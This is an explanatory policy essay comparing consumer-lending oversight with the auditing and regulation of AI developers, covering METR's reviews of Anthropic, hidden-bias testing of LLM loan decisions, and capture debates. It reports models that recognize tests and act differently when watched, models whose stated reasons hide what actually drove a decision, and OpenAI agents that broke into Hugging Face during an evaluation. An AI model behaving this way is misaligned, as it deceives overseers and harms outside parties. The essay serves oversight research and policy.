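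Unlike an ordinary lending model, such as a logistic regression, a language model can often recognize when it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audit found that such awareness shaped a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, but Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how a language model will behave in ordinary use than they are for a lending model.

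### Who can leave

A casual user of a chat service can usually switch to another in a few minutes. She doesn't have to rebuild a credit history, and the new service won't reject her for having a thin credit file. She also has a much wider choice of good substitutes than Teresa has of lenders. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

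Most users also have little reason to fear retaliation, because the developer does not make a new decision about them each time they log in. But Hirschman's warning about easy exit applies to them, since users who leave may never tell the developer what was wrong.

Businesses can find it harder to leave. Suppose a company runs its customer service on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, sending it a billion tokens (short pieces of text) each month and getting 200 million back. Willison (2026) noted that Carbon's introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens was due to double on December 1. The company's monthly bill would then rise from $4,000 to $8,000.

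Suppose switching to a rival's model would save a company $4,000 a month, but rewriting its instructions and retesting everything would cost $60,000. The company would need 15 months to recover that cost, and by then both models would probably be out of date. If it had designed its software to work with either model, switching might cost only $8,000, which it would recover in two months.

The monthly volumes and switching costs are invented, and there is little public evidence on how often businesses change models or what it costs them. The company in the example is locked in by its own earlier work, not by a supplier's private information as a borrower is. It can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, which few borrowers can do. A regulator could find out how much protection businesses need by asking what their last change of model cost and whether they had wanted to change but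 decided against it.

Switching AI services does little for a worker who has lost a skill. Suppose a translator has used AI for her first drafts for three years and can no longer write them quickly herself. Another developer's model may be cheaper, but it won't bring her skill back. She depends on AI in general more than on any one company, so competition between developers may not make her less dependent.

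A person attached to an AI companion may be reluctant to switch to another, even if there are many on the market, because he has confided in this one for a year. He may put up with a higher price, or with the company using his messages in ways he dislikes, rather than leave. He may also be too grateful for the service to complain, as many of the Indian borrowers seemed to be.

Chalkidis and Søgaard link this kind of attachment to users' loneliness and distress, and to design features such as flattery and humanlike behavior. They think assistants should sometimes encourage people to disengage. Companies have no obvious financial reason to build this in, so Chalkidis and Søgaard also call for regulation and public information campaigns. The credit disclosure trials give little reason to expect much from the campaigns. Attached users may already know how much time they spend with a companion,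 just as experienced payday borrowers knew they would borrow again.

### What outsiders can test

A refused loan applicant can't ask the bank to run her application again with a different occupation, and inventing an occupation on a real application would be fraud. But anyone can put the same question to a public language model thousands of times, changing one detail each time.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used this kind of access to look for influences on a model's decisions that are missing from its output. Their software first has a language model read a few applications and suggest details that might affect a decision. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in one such detail and gives both to the model under test. It starts with about 200 applications and adds more while the result is unclear.

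The method reports a detail as a hidden influence only if it changes decisions by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of ideas tried. The method also requires that the model cite the detail as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision changed.

In the study, seven models acted as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. Adding a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of the decisions made by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 applications. Only 12.4 percent of its responses cited religion where the decision changed. In one pair, its response to one version of the application treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while its response to the other said the applicant's creditworthiness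 outweighed the same ratio.

Either explanation would look reasonable to the applicant who received it, and only someone who saw both could tell that the ratio didn't explain the difference. The study also found that the models often cited the detail, which was the usual reason the method did not report a hidden influence. About a third of the hidden influences the method did report are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The models are more than a year old, and current ones may have different specific biases, but a consumer group could repeat the test on them.

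This is an advantage over lending, where the monitor of Upstart's model needed a contract before it could run similar tests. But a deployer can add instructions, documents and filters to a public model, and people outside the company may never see them. The developer can also replace the model before anyone publishes the results, as Upstart did. Queries show how a model behaves but not how the developer trained it or what its internal tests found, so outsiders still depend on whatever access auditors can get.

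### When a bank uses a language model

If a bank uses a language model to decide whether to lend to Teresa, nearly all the evidence from consumer credit still applies. The output is an approval or a refusal, the bank will see whether approved borrowers repay, and the bank owes her reasons if it refuses. Competition among developers does little for her, because the bank chooses the model. She could query the public version of that model, but without the bank's instructions she wouldn't know whether the bank's version would give the same answer.

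If the bank asks the model why it refused Teresa and puts the answer in the notice, the notice may be wrong. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on real loans from the platform LendingClub, without first training them on such loans. The models' explanations of which facts mattered often disagreed with estimates based on Shapley values. Some of these explanations were answers to whether a fact generally helps or hurts an application, given without seeing an applicant. The disagreement therefore doesn't prove that a current model would give inaccurate reasons for refusing Teresa, but a bank would be careless to assume the reasons were accurate.

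A related mistake is to have a language model explain a separate credit model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) warns that the language model may choose factors that sound plausible in lending but played little part in the prediction, so it should not replace methods that examine the credit model directly. Banks could still use a language model to turn the output of those methods into readable letters. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that fluent but ungrounded reasons can be more persuasive than the correct ones, so someone should check the language model's input and also compare the finished letter with the list of factors.

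Suppose the language model refuses Teresa and gives her job as the reason. Its answers can vary from run to run, so the bank submits her application 100 times and gets 70 refusals. When the bank changes her job, it gets 68 refusals. When it instead lowers her card balance from $1,400 to $600, it gets 25. So her card balance was a principal reason for the refusal, and her job probably made little difference. The 30 approvals show that chance also played a part, which is a good reason to review her application again.

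These checks should be affordable for a bank. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 queries to estimate the reasons behind each loan prediction, and the test on Teresa needs 300. The US agencies' April guidance doesn't specifically encourage banks to run them, since it leaves out generative AI. But a bank that sends Teresa a well-written false reason breaks the law whether the mistake came from its own software or from a model it rents. In Europe, a vendor that runs the model and sells the model's verdicts to banks might owe her an explanation too, if the court's reasoning about Schufa also applies to a company that uses a language model to produce its score.

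## Auditors and rule-making for general-purpose AI companies

Developers of general-purpose AI have begun to let outsiders examine their models and records, on terms that vary a lot. To judge these arrangements, as with the monitoring of Upstart, we need to know who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor sees and may publish, and what happens when the auditor and the company disagree.

### A proposal for auditing AI developers

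*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits for companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it protects its models from theft and how its staff use unreleased ones. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain business from such audits.

The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 2 relies less on what the company says about itself. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. One obstacle is that an auditor would have to track the company's computing power to check that it has no undisclosed large model. A lender has little use for a secret model because it profits from a model only by making loans with it, whereas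 an AI developer can profit from a model that only its own staff use.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the company makes a significant change. This would deal with findings about a model the company has already replaced, but nobody has agreed on how large a change has to be to count as significant.

They say an auditor's pay must not depend on the result, but acknowledge that auditors may still be lenient with a client in the hope of more work. They would prefer payment to come from insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but don't yet recommend any one of these because there is so little evidence. Other professions consider an auditor too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its revenue. A firm whose only income came from auditing six equally large AI developers would get about 17 percent from each, exceeding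 both limits.

Many experts on these models own shares in the companies that build them. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, so the proposal bars only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other members of the team may own shares if they disclose them. But an engineer who disclosed $2 million in shares would still lose $100,000 if an unfavorable report cut the price by 5 percent. The rule also doesn't clearly bar a lead auditor from owning shares in a rival, which could give the auditor a reason to be too harsh on the company.

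Some of these rules also appear in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's early standard for evaluations of advanced AI. METR, RAND and six other organizations founded the forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 makes payment independent of results and lets evaluators choose their own methods. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and should report who did the work and what limits the company placed on access and publication. Disclosure may work better here than it did for credit card customers, because the readers are mostly insurers, journalists and regulators, who have the time and training to use it.

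When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabeled box. Arbitrators would settle disputes over access, findings and redactions. A separate body, modeled on the one that oversees US accounting firms, could repeat an audit with the same access, as engineers repeated pollution measurements in the Gujarat trial. But AI has no generally accepted standard for how much risk is acceptable, so disputes like the Upstart impasse seem likely, and an arbitrator would have little basis for settling them.

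### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done some of the most detailed outside reviews. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, some quite cautious. One is that Anthropic's training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden and general misalignment. The report includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

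Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Models that recognize tests make such a risk even harder to detect, and Anthropic itself acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

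The reasons for agreeing matter because they determine how long the agreement will last. Take a developer and an auditor who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 2,000, using these invented figures:

| | Model is capable of it | Model would try | Safeguards would fail | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Auditor | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

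If the next model is certainly capable and nothing else changes, the developer's estimate rises to 1 in 1,000 and the auditor's to 1 in 20. A headline that the auditor agreed with the developer would have hidden this 50-fold difference.

METR also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made METR think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside auditors, because someone who relied on the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and had no way to find out.

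METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. But an unused veto can still have an effect, as an unused penalty can, because a reviewer may soften a draft that the company could block.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on whether the company's models could automate research and development (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

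Theories of capture predict that an auditor will agree with the company it depends on, and METR agreed both times. However, a captured auditor would have little reason to publish such damaging criticism of the argument. METR may have agreed simply because the risk was low. A second auditor with the same access, working separately, could help show whether METR was too lenient.

### More access and more redactions

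Anthropic has since offered METR much closer access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that in October six METR staff began getting nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. They also got company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

In November METR published two results of this arrangement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic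 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The auditor saw far more than before, but the public still could not check the main evidence. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it, which is valuable because readers at least know that something is missing. But they can't safely assume that the redacted material is damaging, since an honest company would also hide research results from its rivals. A second auditor bound by the same secrecy could check the evidence without publishing it.

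Redaction can be lighter than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### Can METR afford to be harsh?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts valuable free access to their models. Some of its funding came through a grant-maker whose main donors, according to Gyges, are investors in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have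 legal authority, whereas Anthropic can tell METR to leave.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Friendships don't prove that METR slanted its findings, and the October review doesn't look like a favor to a friend. The point about access is harder to answer. METR's position is a little like Teresa's, because if it complains, it could lose something it can't get elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, acknowledge that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access to future models.

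METR also depends on Anthropic for much of its information. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied largely on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

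In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Even a perfectly independent auditor might therefore have to rely on opinion, whereas the auditors in Gujarat could take measurements. This makes it more important for auditors to publish their reasoning, and more harmful when a company redacts the evidence for it.

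### Six companies and a deadline

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would each hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of their models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies are also to form internal safety teams by the end of December and announce plans for technical controls. They should have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

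These commitments are voluntary, and as Stan points out, they include no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that ends in 2028. The list also doesn't specify what the auditors may see or publish.

| | METR's October review | METR's November assessment | White House commitments | Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
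| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Each company | The company, on standard terms |
| Who pays | METR takes no cash from developers | METR takes no cash from developers | Presumably each company | Preferably someone other than the company |
| What the auditor sees | The internal risk report | Extensive internal data | Not stated | Models, records and staff, depending on the level |
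| What the auditor may publish | Anything Anthropic does not veto or redact | Conclusions, and evidence Anthropic does not redact | Not stated | A summary, with the full report going to the board |
| What follows a disagreement | METR states its view | METR states its view | Not stated | Arbitration |

Six companies looking for auditors in the same month may also struggle to find good ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on safety evaluations of this kind. They warned that increasing demand faster than supply encourages auditors to cut corners.

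Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pool money for independent assessments, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers. A pool would make an auditor less dependent on any one client. But the auditors would still have reason to please the industry as a whole if its association also chose them, which was not the case in the Gujarat trial.

We will be able to tell fairly soon whether the White House commitments have any effect. If companies publish the terms on which they hire auditors and keep auditors who criticize them, the commitments are having some effect. If auditors report no serious problems in two years while researchers without inside access keep finding them, the audits are probably too narrow or too lenient.

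### How companies influence the rules

Developers can also influence what the law will require of them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in 9. Because these findings are expert opinions, they don't show how often the methods work.

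*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines one form of influence, using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from government, universities, civil society and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. In the study's statistical model, a comment of average length cites about 4 sources if it comes from a business and about 10 if it comes from a university. Businesses mostly cited websites.

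The researchers conclude that companies probably don't capture AI policy by controlling information through comments alone. This is somewhat surprising given Wagner's account of agencies overwhelmed by technical submissions, but it doesn't refute her, because her concern is volume and the study compares comments of equal length. A company that cites half as many sources per page but sends five times as many pages still takes up more of an agency's time. The study also doesn't measure whether a comment changed anything, and many of the proposals have not led to rules.

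The study found that citing one's own work was common, but 38 commenters, or 5 percent of those the researchers could analyze, accounted for 55 percent of such citations. These 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Of the research that universities cited, 40 percent was their own, compared with 16 percent for businesses. This contradicts the researchers' statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

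The two studies are consistent if companies do most of their persuading before an agency asks for comments. By the time it asks, officials may have already decided which problems need a rule.

### Rules that exclude rivals and rules that are too weak

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and put evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

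People use "regulatory capture" to describe two different fears. One is that large companies will obtain strict rules that keep out competitors, as Stigler expected. The other is that they will obtain rules too weak to restrain them.

The first argument for Sacks's charge is that fixed costs would be hardest on small developers, as audit costs are on small lenders. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so a law that required them would cost its rivals more. A waiting period could also protect the leader, because a company that is five months ahead stays five months ahead if every company has to wait 90 days at the same stage. And a newcomer with few lawyers may find it much harder to persuade an official to approve a training run.

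In Amodei's favor, the law would apply to the most advanced developers, so a small company might not face these costs until it had nearly caught up. The power to block training would also threaten Anthropic, which builds some of the strongest models. And if competition pushes every developer to take risks that none would choose alone, only a rule that binds them all can help. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Elon Musk, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown. They would be unlikely to help Anthropic shut out their own companies, though all four companies could gain from keeping out other competitors.

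There are also good reasons to fear weak rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company could sincerely ask for federal audits and still benefit if the same bill removed stricter duties in California or Colorado. The best counterargument is that one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state rules, especially for small companies.

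Both charges of capture are premature by Carpenter and Moss's test. A proposal has not shifted policy, and its usefulness to Anthropic doesn't show that it is bad for the public. We would learn more from a bill's details than from who supports it. High fixed costs and hard-to-get licences would support the first fear, and voluntary standards that replace state law would support the second.

The obvious remedies conflict, since lighter rules help newcomers but may not restrain anyone. Charging for audits in proportion to revenue would ease this conflict, because small and large companies could then face equally strict audits. State laws could also stay in force until the federal rules are in effect and being enforced.

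### Employees, courts and consumer protection

AI developers face pressure from their own employees, which has no close parallel in the credit record. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Hirschman would expect these employees to have influence, because a skilled researcher can credibly threaten to leave for a competitor. They also know things that no regulator does, and signing in large numbers makes it harder for an employer to punish any one of them.

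Employees are still an unreliable check. Those who own shares may lose money if their employer slows down, and a letter about policy gives an auditor no facts to examine. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for employees to tell auditors about withheld information, and possibly rewards for doing so.

Lawsuits are another way to hold AI companies to account, and one more familiar from lending. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Unlike METR, a court can order a company to hand over documents or pay a penalty. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage,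 which is a serious weakness if the harm might be catastrophic.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI. If that argument succeeds, executives may become more careful about what they say in public, which would deprive outsiders of a useful source of warnings.

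The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency can act against deceptive practices without a new AI law. This could give voluntary promises some legal force, since a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers.

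Companies could respond by promising less. Brundage and colleagues find that developers' claims about their safeguards are already often too vague to verify. Vague claims are also harder to call deceptive, and credit lenders have a similar reason to keep refusal notices vague. Researchers could compare developers' safety policies before and after October 2026 and count the promises an outsider could test. If the number falls most at the companies under investigation, the agency would need to require specific claims as well as punish false ones.
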